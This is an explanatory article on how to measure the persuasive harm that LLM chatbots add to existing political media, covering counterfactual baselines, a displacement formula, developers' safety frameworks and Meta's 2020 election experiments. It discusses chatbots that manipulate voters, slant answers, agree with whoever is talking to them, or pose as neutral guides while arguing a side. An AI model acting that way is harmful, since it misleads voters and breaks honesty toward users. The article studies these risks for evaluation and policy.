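# Measuring the persuasive harm that language models add to existing media

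## What added persuasive harm is and why it needs a comparison

Chatbots built on large language models can change people's minds about politics, and a growing number of experiments measure by how much. Whether they leave anyone worse off is a separate question, because their users already see campaign ads, news feeds and search results and talk to opinionated relatives, all of which change minds too. Marginal persuasive harm is the harm from changed beliefs or behaviour with a chatbot available, minus the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe both quantities for the same people at the same time, and most of the difficulty in this field comes from finding a reasonable estimate of the missing one.

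An imaginary California voter has 14 propositions on her ballot in the autumn of 2026, by the count in Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026). She leans yes on one of them, asks a chatbot a few questions, reads that the measure would cost more than she had thought, and votes no. The chatbot changed her vote only if she would otherwise have stuck with her first hunch. Without it, she might have searched the web and found the same cost estimate in the first article she opened, or seen an attack ad that weekend that turned her against the measure with a worse argument. In either case, she would still have voted no.

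Voters differ in what they would have done without a language model. In *Who should I vote for?* (2026), which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted from The New York Times, Rikki Powers of Baltimore spent about 20 hours on research before his previous vote and one hour, with Claude, before the latest. Chris Johnson of Atlanta used to read the print edition of his local paper. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Adam Johnson of West Virginia spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT instead of a friend or relative. Researchers call this kind of replacement "displacement". The Columbia political scientist Yamil Velez said in the Inquirer article, "It is important to think about what is the alternative," and added that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office.

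### Persuasion, harm and the subtraction

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* defines persuasion as "the process of altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter". Persuasion is not harmful in itself. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the persuasion researcher Ben Tappin notes that a chatbot which wins voters over with accurate information and reasonable arguments is not obviously harming them. Persuasive harm is damage caused by a change in what people believe or do. If the cost estimate that persuaded our voter was correct, the chatbot probably did her a service. But if the chatbot made the figure up, she voted on a falsehood, and other Californians live with the result as well. Telling these cases apart requires a separate test, because measuring the shift in opinion does not show which one occurred.

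Marginal persuasive harm is H₁ − H₀, where H₁ is the harm with the chatbot available and H₀ is the harm without it. It can be negative. Political ads are full of spin and cherry-picking, as Tappin says, so a chatbot that displaces them could occasionally mislead people and still leave them less misled overall.

The subtraction came into AI policy through a debate about open models, whose weights anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) offers a framework for judging how much misuse risk such models add. An analyst names the threat, estimates the risk and defences that exist without the models, and only then looks for evidence that the models increase the risk. The analyst also asks how hard the increase would be to defend against and writes down the assumptions. For information seeking, *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence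 for Information Access* (2024) compares model-based search with existing web search. For some threats, H₀ can come from records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, builds its "baseline risk" from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment. There are no incident reports for voters misled by an ad, so H₀ for persuasion has to be estimated mostly from comparison groups.

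The measured effect of a chatbot conversation depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people like our voter rate a measure at 60 on a 0–100 scale if left alone, 51 after a web search, 50 after an ad and 48 after a chatbot conversation. The same conversation lowers the rating by 12 points compared with nothing, 3 compared with the search and 2 compared with the ad. Tappin compares this to medicine, where researchers test new drugs against the existing standard of care because that is what patients would otherwise get. A new drug may work better than a placebo but still be less effective than the standard treatment.

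A large measured effect does not by itself mean large added harm. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. About 500 people took part, according to Scientific American, and Smithsonian magazine reported that the chatbots moved their opinions by roughly 10 to 14 points. That is a big shift for political persuasion, but it is on a rating scale, and someone whose support drops from 80 to 68 probably still votes yes. The result also doesn't show how much a leaflet or an evening of searching would have moved the same people, or how many voters would ever have such a conversation with a chatbot.

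The opposite mistake is also possible. A source that shifts everyone by 0.2 percentage points changes twice as many votes as one that shifts 1 percent of the electorate by 10 percentage points.

The comparison also matters legally. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause people to make "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", where significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means with no AI at all, with a different version of the same system, or with the other sources a person might have used.

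### How an experiment supplies the missing half

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each person has one outcome if she uses the chatbot, Y(1), and another if she does not, Y(0). The chatbot's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of these outcomes ever happens. Comparing her opinion before and after the chat does not solve this problem, because she may have received a mailer in between, or being asked about the measure may have made her think more about it.

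If researchers randomly assign who gets the chatbot, the two groups will be alike on average in age, party, interest in politics and everything else, including traits nobody measured. The mean outcome of the group without the chatbot then estimates what the other group's mean would have been without it. The average treatment effect is the difference in means that assignment causes. Because it is an average, it can hide large differences in how people respond. If a chatbot pushed half its users left and half right by the same amount, the average effect would be zero.

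In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher ran a trial close to our voter's situation. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 Californians through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and assigned each person one of three ballot propositions. About half got a chatbot that drew only on the official voter guide, and the rest got the guide as a web page. Both groups then took a quiz with their source open. The guide group answered 75.7 percent of the harder questions correctly, and the chatbot group did 13.7 percentage points better.

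That result can be reported in three different units. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Relative to the guide group's score, the gain is 18 percent, which sounds larger than the same gain in percentage points. Researchers also divide effects by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, to compare outcomes on different scales. Scores here had a standard deviation of 28 points, so the gain is about half a standard deviation. A reader who confuses these units can easily misjudge the size of an effect by a factor of several.

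After the quiz, participants could return to their source during the following week, and about one in seven did. Those who returned to BallotBot scored 9.2 points higher on a second quiz than those who did not, but the chatbot may not have caused the difference, because participants chose whether to return. The returners were older, and only 4 percent of them were Republicans, compared with 18 percent of the rest. People who choose to look things up may also do better on quizzes anyway. The usual way to avoid this selection problem is to compare everyone assigned to the chatbot with everyone assigned to the alternative, whether or not they used their assigned source. The difference between the groups is the intention-to-treat effect. If one in ten people accept an offered chat and it moves each of them by 10 points, the intention-to-treat effect of the offer is 1 point.

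Ash and colleagues also asked people after election day how they had voted. Every estimate of an effect has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the random draw. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions.

| Proposition | Voters | Effect on voting yes, in percentage points | 95% interval |
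|---|---|---|---|
| 32, minimum wage | 262 | +1.0 | −10.0 to +12.0 |
| 33, rent control | 218 | +8.6 | −4.7 to +21.9 |
| 36, drug and theft penalties | 240 | +9.0 | −3.3 to +21.3 |

All three intervals include zero, so the trial detected no effect on the vote. They also include effects large enough to decide elections such as the vote on Proposition 32, which lost by less than three points. Ash and colleagues rightly describe the estimates as imprecise, but the intervals don't support their conclusion that the chatbot "did not change voting decisions".

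A null result can support the claim that an effect is small, but only if the interval around the estimate is narrow. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models instructed to argue a side moved people's attitudes, while models that merely discussed the topic had no detectable effect. The researchers had set in advance the smallest effect they would care about, and the interval for the discussion-only chats was narrow enough to exclude it.

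What the comparison group does matters as much as its size. Many trials give it a placebo, a time-filling task unrelated to the topic, so that both groups go through a similar survey and differ only in the persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video unrelated to immigration while others talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition. The chatbot raised support by 0.363 points more than the placebo on a five-point scale, with an interval of about 0.31 to 0.42. On the tuition question alone, the share in favour was roughly 13 percentage points higher right after the chat and about 5 points higher some weeks later. A placebo is only one possible counterfactual baseline, the situation researchers compare the outcome with. They could instead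 use another source, a person's usual media or a whole society without chatbots, and each would give a different answer.

An ordinary randomized trial can't show what a society without chatbots would be like, because one person's treatment can change another person's outcome, a problem statisticians call interference. Our voter may persuade her husband, and if he is in the control group, the trial will understate the chatbot's effect. Wide adoption also changes the alternatives to chatbots. As Tappin puts it, the friend you would have called may be busy with her own chatbot. According to the article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points. Voters who never use a chatbot will see that material too.

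### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must receive a message, meaning that it reaches her and she pays attention, before she can accept or reject it. Chen and colleagues apply this to chatbots and observe that nearly all the research measures acceptance alone. This is because experimenters need people to take in the message, so they pay them to do so. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. Forced exposure is a sensible way to learn how convincing a message is, but it skips the first step, where most political messages fail.

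Across a population, the effect is roughly the share of people who receive the message times the average effect on those who do. Chen and colleagues roughly estimated that share by running ads on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. The ads reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, a rate below 1 percent. If each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect from the survey experiment, the conversations would change about one mind for every 2,300 people who saw the ad. This may overestimate the effect, since the survey participants engaged more with the chatbot than the people from Meta did.

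Reception also varies far more than acceptance. According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, high-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) give the difficulty of reaching audiences as one reason generative AI mattered less in the 2024 elections than many had predicted.

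Our voter did not need an ad to start her conversation. About half of American adults use chatbots, NPR reported from Pew Research Center figures, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them. An assistant that people already consult can reach them easily. But it is usually not instructed to argue a side, and the measured effects have been much smaller without such instructions. A campaign's chatbot has those instructions but lacks the audience. The most worrying case is an assistant that has a large audience and also pushes a position, and neither kind of experiment measures it directly.

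Social media is the closest precedent, because people could also receive its content with little effort and the public was sure its effects were large. Large experiments around the 2020 US election then found mostly null results, including on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and the opposing one. Researchers have since argued over whether the platforms had little effect or the experiments made the wrong comparisons.

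## Which world to compare with

"Without the chatbot" can mean several things. For the California voter with 14 propositions on her ballot, it might mean that she reads nothing about a given proposition, spends an afternoon with the official voter guide, or does whatever she would otherwise have done that week. It might also mean a country where nobody has a chatbot and campaigns have never had to think about them. The right comparison depends on the decision someone has to make.

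### Four baselines

| Baseline | What the comparison group gets | Question it answers | A decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-treatment | No persuasion on the topic, usually a placebo task | Can this chatbot change minds at all? | Whether a developer should study a model more closely before release |
| Matched-source | Another source for the same purpose, such as an ad, a static text or a search engine | Does the chatbot change minds more than that source does? | Whether an election office should offer a chatbot or only a written guide |
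| Usual-media | The media they would have used anyway | What changes when these people get the chatbot? | Whether a provider should let its assistant answer political questions |
| Whole-system | A world in which nobody has the chatbot and everyone has adjusted to that | How is society different because the chatbot exists? | Whether a legislature should restrict such chatbots in general |

A no-treatment baseline, such as a placebo video, is the easiest to reproduce. The video stays the same whatever ads are running, so a developer can test a model and its successor months apart and compare the results. A no-treatment baseline is also right for people who would otherwise have looked nothing up, which probably describes many voters on many ballot measures. For everyone else, it overstates what the chatbot adds, because the estimate includes changes that an ad or an article would have caused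 anyway.

The result of a matched-source comparison depends heavily on which source is chosen. A chatbot that gets a tenth of its facts wrong looks bad next to California's official guide and might look good next to an attack ad. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, partly because the correct answers needed to score either one may be unavailable. But while an organisation knows which process it is replacing, researchers who study voters have to guess what those voters would have used instead of a chatbot, and this would differ from voter to voter.

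With a usual-media baseline, researchers don't have to guess what media people would otherwise use, because the comparison group chooses for itself. This baseline comes closest to measuring the marginal harm to an individual user. However, her usual media may now include chatbots. A trial that offers people a new chatbot in late 2026 partly compares it with the ones they already have. To learn what chatbots in general add, researchers could pay a randomly chosen group to stop using them for a few weeks, although the people around them would keep using them.

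Researchers could get closer to the whole-system baseline by randomizing entire towns. This would capture what neighbours tell each other, but national campaigns and newspapers would still adapt to the chatbots in other towns. Comparing countries or decades would mix the effect of language models with every other difference between them. Legislators considering a general restriction need the whole-system baseline most, but they will have to accept an estimate that depends on assumptions.

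Researchers can also keep the chatbot and vary one feature of it. In a manipulation study, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to a baseline with no AI, an AI with explicit steering, or an AI with non-explicit steering. The difference between the two AI groups shows what the explicit steering adds, which helps a developer decide which instructions to permit. That difference could be large even if the AI with non-explicit steering had no more effect than the baseline, or small because both AIs were highly manipulative.

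### Accounting for displacement

Suppose researchers know how much a chatbot and its main rival each change minds compared with nothing. They can then estimate what the chatbot adds across a population:

added effect = p × (T − d × S)

Here p is the share of people who have a political conversation with a chatbot, d is the share of those conversations that replace another source, and T and S are the effects of the conversation and the replaced source, each compared with no exposure to either.

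In an invented example with 10,000 voters, suppose p = 0.10, T = 5 percentage points toward voting "no", d = 0.6 and S = 3 points. One thousand people talk to the chatbot, which produces 50 more "no" votes than if they had seen nothing. But 600 of them would otherwise have used another source, which would have produced 18 extra "no" votes. The chatbot therefore adds 32 "no" votes, or 0.32 points across the population. Ignoring displacement would give an estimate of 0.50 points, which is more than 50% too high.

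The formula also shows how the baselines are related. If d is 0, nobody would have used another source, and T − d × S is the no-treatment result, T. If d is 1, every conversation replaces another source, and the result is T − S, the matched-source result. For most chatbots d is between 0 and 1, so researchers who have results from both kinds of experiment can approximate a usual-media trial without running one, if they know what people would otherwise have used.

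Displacement matters most when a chatbot persuades little. Suppose an ordinary assistant that nobody has told to argue a side moves people by only 1 point. With the other numbers unchanged, the added effect is 0.10 × (1 − 1.8), or −0.08 points. The assistant produces 10 extra no votes, while the sources it displaced would have produced 18. For a campaign's chatbot, d is probably close to zero, because the chatbot mostly reaches people who were not looking for information.

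These figures count changed votes, so measuring harm takes another step. Suppose 1 of the chatbot's 5 points comes from false or misleading claims, compared with 2 of the displaced source's 3 points. The formula then gives 0.10 × (1 − 0.6 × 2), or −0.02 points, for misleading influence. Per 10,000 people, the chatbot would change 32 more votes overall but two fewer through false or misleading claims.

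The arithmetic assumes that effects are additive, meaning that a conversation moves our voter equally far whatever else she has seen. If she has already learned from an ad what the measure costs, a chatbot that repeats the figure may add nothing. If the chatbot makes her distrust political ads, the next ad will have less effect than usual. The formula accounts for neither case. It also assumes no interference, so it leaves out the husband she persuades and the strategists who rewrite their websites for chatbots to read.

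The inputs also have to describe the right people. T should be the average effect on people who actually have these conversations, and S the average effect on people who would have used the other source. Paid participants in a survey experiment may differ from both groups, which is one reason researchers apply a deflator, a fraction that shrinks a survey effect to a more realistic size. Displacement is also usually partial. The hour that Rikki Powers of Baltimore spent with Claude displaced many sources, some of which may have pushed Powers's views in opposite directions.

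Because opposite effects cancel in an average, researchers sometimes need to apply the formula to each camp separately. Suppose half the voters support a measure, half oppose it, and the chatbot tends to agree with whoever is talking to it. Each conversation raises support by 5 points among supporters and lowers it by 5 among opponents. The displaced sources would have moved each camp in the same direction by 3 points. With p and d as before, the chatbot adds 0.32 points of support in one camp and removes 0.32 in the other. The average effect is zero, and the measure does about as well as it would have without the chatbot, but the gap between the camps grows by 0.64 points.

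Now suppose the displaced sources were strongly partisan and would have moved each camp 10 points further out. The added effect in each camp is 0.10 × (5 − 6), or 0.1 points back toward the middle. The gap therefore ends up 0.2 points narrower than it would have been without the chatbot, even though every conversation pushed somebody outward. Researchers studying polarization need to estimate effects separately for groups they chose in advance and compare the resulting gap with the gap in the comparison group.

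### The marginal risk framework

Before using the formula, somebody must decide which harm to look for and what else could cause it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their colleagues, covers those decisions in a six-step framework based on threat modelling in computer security. We can apply the steps to a case where a group opposed to our voter's measure takes an open model, trains it to argue for a no vote, and puts it online as a neutral voter guide.

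1. The analyst names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A local pressure group and a foreign government would go about this differently.
2. She estimates the risk that exists without the model. The group could already post misleading leaflets that look like official guides.
3. She lists the defences that exist without it, such as fact-checking by local reporters, disclosure rules and the other side's ads.
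4. She looks for evidence that the model adds risk beyond what those defences can handle. Here she would want to know whether the chatbot misleads readers more than the leaflet, and how many people would ever open it.
5. She considers how hard the new risk would be to defend against, given that defenders adapt and can use AI themselves.
6. She writes down her uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how much more persuasive or cheaper the next model will be.

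Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues used these steps to review seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The study of disinformation, the closest of the seven to political persuasion, addressed neither existing defences nor the evidence for marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk.

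Applying the framework doesn't always give reassuring results. The marginal risk of open models was judged low for software that finds security flaws automatically, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. It was judged considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had existed for decades, but open models let people with no skill produce images of specific individuals, and there were already documented victims. A new tool can add a lot to an old harm if it makes that harm much easier to cause.

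They also acknowledge that the framework offers no way to weigh risks against benefits and does not cover threats nobody has thought of. Some cases of persuasion are hard to fit into it. The framework is for misuse, so its first step requires a malicious actor, but an assistant may give slightly slanted answers to millions of people without anyone intending or exploiting the slant. An analyst can still estimate what those people would have read instead, but she will have to start from the pattern of answers.

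### A fixed baseline or a moving one

Marginal harm is always measured against a baseline, and the framework leaves the choice of baseline open. An analyst can compare a model with the status quo or with a hypothetical alternative, such as releasing the same model behind a company's own interface. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines used for advanced AI: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model.

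*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* narrows the choice to two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk, so each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

Harm can accumulate if each new model is compared only with the models already out. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it adds less than 0.05 points of harmful vote change by that comparison. Eight models in a row each add 0.04, so each one passes. Compared with a world without chatbots, the total is now 0.32 points, more than six times the limit, though nobody ever decided to accept that much. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one company drops its safeguards,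 its model becomes the baseline, and other companies lower their safeguards to keep up.

Comparison with competitors has a further problem when several companies cause the same harm. Williams and colleagues use the analogy of a worker who spends his career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to make him ill. Each mine owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without that particular mine, but some courts would hold all of them liable anyway. Similarly, if three chatbots would all give a voter the same false figure, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each has a marginal harm of zero. Removing all three would leave her better informed, so marginal harms measured one company at a time may not add up to the total.

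Companies that use a competitor's model as the baseline reason that once a dangerous model is available, another one like it makes little difference. This might be roughly true for a terrorist seeking help with a weapon, though Williams and colleagues doubt even that, because he would have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They also point out that when models harm ordinary users by accident, such as through bad health advice, the total harm grows with the number of people exposed.

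Political persuasion by an everyday assistant looks much more like the health advice, because voters use the model on their phone rather than seek out the most manipulative one. A company that excuses its model by pointing to an equally manipulative rival is assuming, in the displacement formula, that S equals T and that d is 1, meaning that all its users would otherwise have had the same conversation with the rival. If only 30 percent would have, and the rest would have consulted nothing, the model still adds 70 percent of its full effect.

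Marginal assessment is still worth doing despite these problems. The absolute amount of harm is often unknowable. Nobody can say how many voters all media combined misled in the last election, but a trial can measure whether one source misleads more than another. Marginal assessment also keeps attention on what a decision would change. A provider that looked only at its assistant's errors might block political questions and send our voter to a website that makes more errors. Williams and colleagues mention a similar principle in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be overall at least as safe as the existing state of the art. They consider marginal assessment sensible in general but object specifically to using competitors as the baseline.

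The "boiling frog" objection depends mostly on the baseline moving, which developers can prevent by setting it at a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they are using, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable. It seems reasonable to ask for both pre-AI and post-AI figures, since a company can use the post-AI figure to decide about one release, while everyone else can use the pre-AI figure to judge whether the accumulated effect is tolerable.

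For persuasion, though, a fixed baseline gets harder to measure every year. Researchers can't randomly assign anyone to the media of 2021. They can use old studies of ads and news to estimate how media influenced people at the time, but audiences and habits have changed since, partly because of chatbots. The pre-AI figure will always be a reconstruction, so its error margins should be wider than those of a trial run today.

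### How developers treat persuasion

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that specify which dangers they test for before releasing a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that these frameworks typically cover a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. Persuasion doesn't fit easily among them because its effects are usually gradual and spread thinly over many people. OpenAI and Google have handled this problem in different ways.

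OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion, which was one of four risk categories in the first version, from 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit these criteria and that many of them need systemic or societal solutions. It said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

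Some critics objected when OpenAI removed persuasion from its list. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The decision is defensible under the definition OpenAI chose, which is based on deaths and financial losses, since nothing in the experiments on chatbots and voters comes near thousands of deaths. But a chatbot that tipped a national election with false claims might not cause deaths or losses that an analyst could trace, so leaving persuasion off the list is weak evidence that the harm is small.

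"Net new" is a marginal test with a fixed, pre-AI baseline. An outcome counts only if nobody could achieve it with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, and without frontier AI. An outcome described only as swaying voters with misleading arguments plainly fails. But OpenAI's wording also covers scale, actor and cost, so a small group holding a million tailored conversations for a few thousand dollars might pass. OpenAI didn't publish an assessment of persuasion against each criterion, so it is unclear how it would treat that case.

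The framework also has a section on marginal risk relative to competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, that it says so publicly, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. The section applies only to the tracked categories, so it doesn't currently cover persuasion.

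OpenAI (2026) returned to manipulation on 28 May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it to include influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it sets no tiers and names no baseline for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand. OpenAI does name a baseline for biological and chemical weapons, where it considers how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

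OpenAI said in May that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Its stated reasons concerned cybersecurity, monitoring and alignment, not persuasion.

Google has gone further in its written policy, adding a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, still marks the level as exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI. Google gives no number for "substantially" or "severe",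 so an outsider couldn't tell from a published trial whether the model tested had reached the level.

That footnote defines the threshold by comparison with a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold, it also considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It gives the example that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It also considers how well its safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model and how often related incidents have happened. So Google could find that a model is dangerously manipulative compared with a world without generative AI and still release it, partly because competitors' models are just as bad. This reasoning assumes that users would otherwise have met the same manipulation elsewhere, which needs evidence when a company's products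 reach as many people as Google's do.

Other companies have also used competitors' models as a reference point. Williams and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of 13 organisations in October 2025 and found that at least six referred to such models explicitly or implicitly. Meta's version at the time set an especially demanding test, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if the harmful scenario would not occur "without this particular model". If this test were applied to persuasion, almost no chatbot would reach the threshold, because somebody else could nearly always have made the same argument.

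With monitoring, which OpenAI prefers, investigators can catch an influence operation that no test before release would have predicted, and they see real users instead of paid participants. But a monitoring team that finds 10,000 manipulative conversations doesn't know what those users would have read otherwise, or how many of them changed their minds. To find that out, the company would have to withhold or alter the feature for a random group of users and compare them with the rest.

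## The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Meta, then called Facebook, ran experiments of this kind around the 2020 US presidential election. It altered or switched off Facebook and Instagram for randomly chosen volunteers, and a team of academics and Meta researchers compared them with volunteers who kept the usual platforms.

The experiments measured Facebook's effect by having the treatment group stop using it while the control group continued. The treatment group therefore provided the counterfactual baseline, whereas in a chatbot trial the control group does. If people who leave Facebook end up knowing less about the news, then Facebook was adding to their knowledge.

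### Who controlled the research

Facebook (2020) announced the project in August. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside academics and chose 15 others to join them. According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the academics proposed and selected the research questions, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plans and the text of the papers, and Meta could not block publication. Meta paid the research costs but did not pay the academics for their work, although several had other funding or financial ties to the company.

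Meta and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, collected the data. According to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Meta also wrote the code that processed the raw platform records, and the academics reviewed it. The academics saw only aggregated figures for users who had not joined an experiment. Other researchers can now apply to use de-identified data through an archive at the University of Michigan.

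Participants joined through survey invitations at the top of their feeds and gave informed consent. They could withdraw during the study, and the researchers had a rule, borrowed from clinical trials, for stopping early if people's welfare changed much more than expected. The teams also preregistered their analyses, filing a public plan before they had the data. For the deactivation experiment, they filed it on 22 September 2020, the day before Meta began switching off accounts, and updated it on 3 November, the day before the first post-election survey opened. The plan specified the main outcomes, the subgroups and the threshold for calling a result significant. With so many outcomes to choose from, researchers without a plan could easily have found a striking result by chance and published it.

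Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, an independent observer of the project, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission from Meta", a phrase he discusses in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He also wrote that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as quoted by Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Preregistration and the academics' control over the text made it hard for Meta to bury or soften a result, but did less to limit its influence on which questions the researchers considered.

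### What people saw on Facebook

Politics was a small part of an ordinary Facebook feed in 2020. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used data on all active adult users in the United States. For the median user, political posts made up 6.9 percent of the feed and news 6.7 percent. About half of the posts the median user saw came from like-minded sources, meaning friends, Pages and groups that Facebook's software classified as sharing the user's political leaning, and about 15 percent came from sources that leaned the other way. These shares include nonpolitical posts. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of the posts they saw from like-minded sources.

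Audiences for political news were more divided. Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and their colleagues used aggregated data to study which political news links 208 million US adults were exposed to from September 2020 to the start of February 2021. For each link, Iyer explains, they compared the people who could have seen it, those whose feeds showed it, and those who clicked on it or reacted to it. The audiences grew more segregated at each step. Among people who saw the links, the segregation index was around 0.35, which means roughly that the news sites conservatives saw had audiences 35 percentage points more conservative than those of the sites liberals saw.

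Links from Pages and groups had more one-sided audiences than links from friends. Far more links reached almost only conservatives than almost only liberals. Of the widely posted political news links that Meta's fact-checkers rated false, 97 percent had more conservative than liberal viewers, though links rated false were a very small share of the total.

Because the study of 208 million users has no comparison group, it cannot show whether the links changed anyone's mind, or how divided the audiences would have been under another ranking. It does show that the experiments had little political material to alter, since posts with political news links made up only 3.9 percent of what users saw. It also shows that exposure to false stories was uneven, so an average over all users could miss an effect on a small, heavily exposed group. A 2026 paper from the project, listed on the NYU Center for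 Social Media and Politics' *US 2020 Election Study* page, found similar concentration in covert influence networks. These networks reached at least 37 million US Facebook users, and 3 of the 49 accounted for over 70 percent of the users reached.

### Three changes to the feed

In three experiments, people kept using the platform while researchers changed what their feeds showed for about three months. These experiments measure what one feature of Facebook adds, much as a trial can give everyone the same chatbot and vary one of its instructions.

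Few of the users who saw an invitation agreed to take part. In the experiment on reshared posts, 193,880 of the 14.6 million users who saw one consented, or 1.3 percent. The control group also spent 73 percent more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. The researchers therefore weighted the survey answers to resemble the wider population of users, which makes the estimates more representative but less precise. The three experiments appear to have shared a control group on Facebook, because the control group in each got 53.7 percent of its posts from like-minded sources. If so, a fluke in that group would affect all three results.

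**Chronological feeds.** Facebook and Instagram normally rank posts by how relevant and engaging a user is likely to find them. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and their colleagues gave some users a feed with the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). The chronological group spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than the control group (37 percent more than the average user, compared with 73 percent more). Some of those users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

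On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, 2.6 percent on average, rose by 69 percent under the chronological feed. The share of political posts rose by 15 percent, and the share of uncivil posts fell by 43 percent. People with this feed also spent less time on Facebook, so a larger share did not always mean more posts. If the number of posts they saw fell in proportion to their time, they saw about 9 percent fewer political posts but a third more posts from untrustworthy sources.

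None of this detectably changed affective polarization, disagreement on issues or turnout. Cunningham, in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, puts the effect on affective polarization at less than 0.03 standard deviations in each of the three feed experiments. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be less than one point. Knowledge of recent news may have fallen slightly. Eckles (2023), in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, reports an estimate of −0.035 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.061 to −0.008. Eckles, who used to work for Facebook, took this from the unweighted results, so it describes the participants, not users in general. The main weighted analysis found no significant change in political knowledge.

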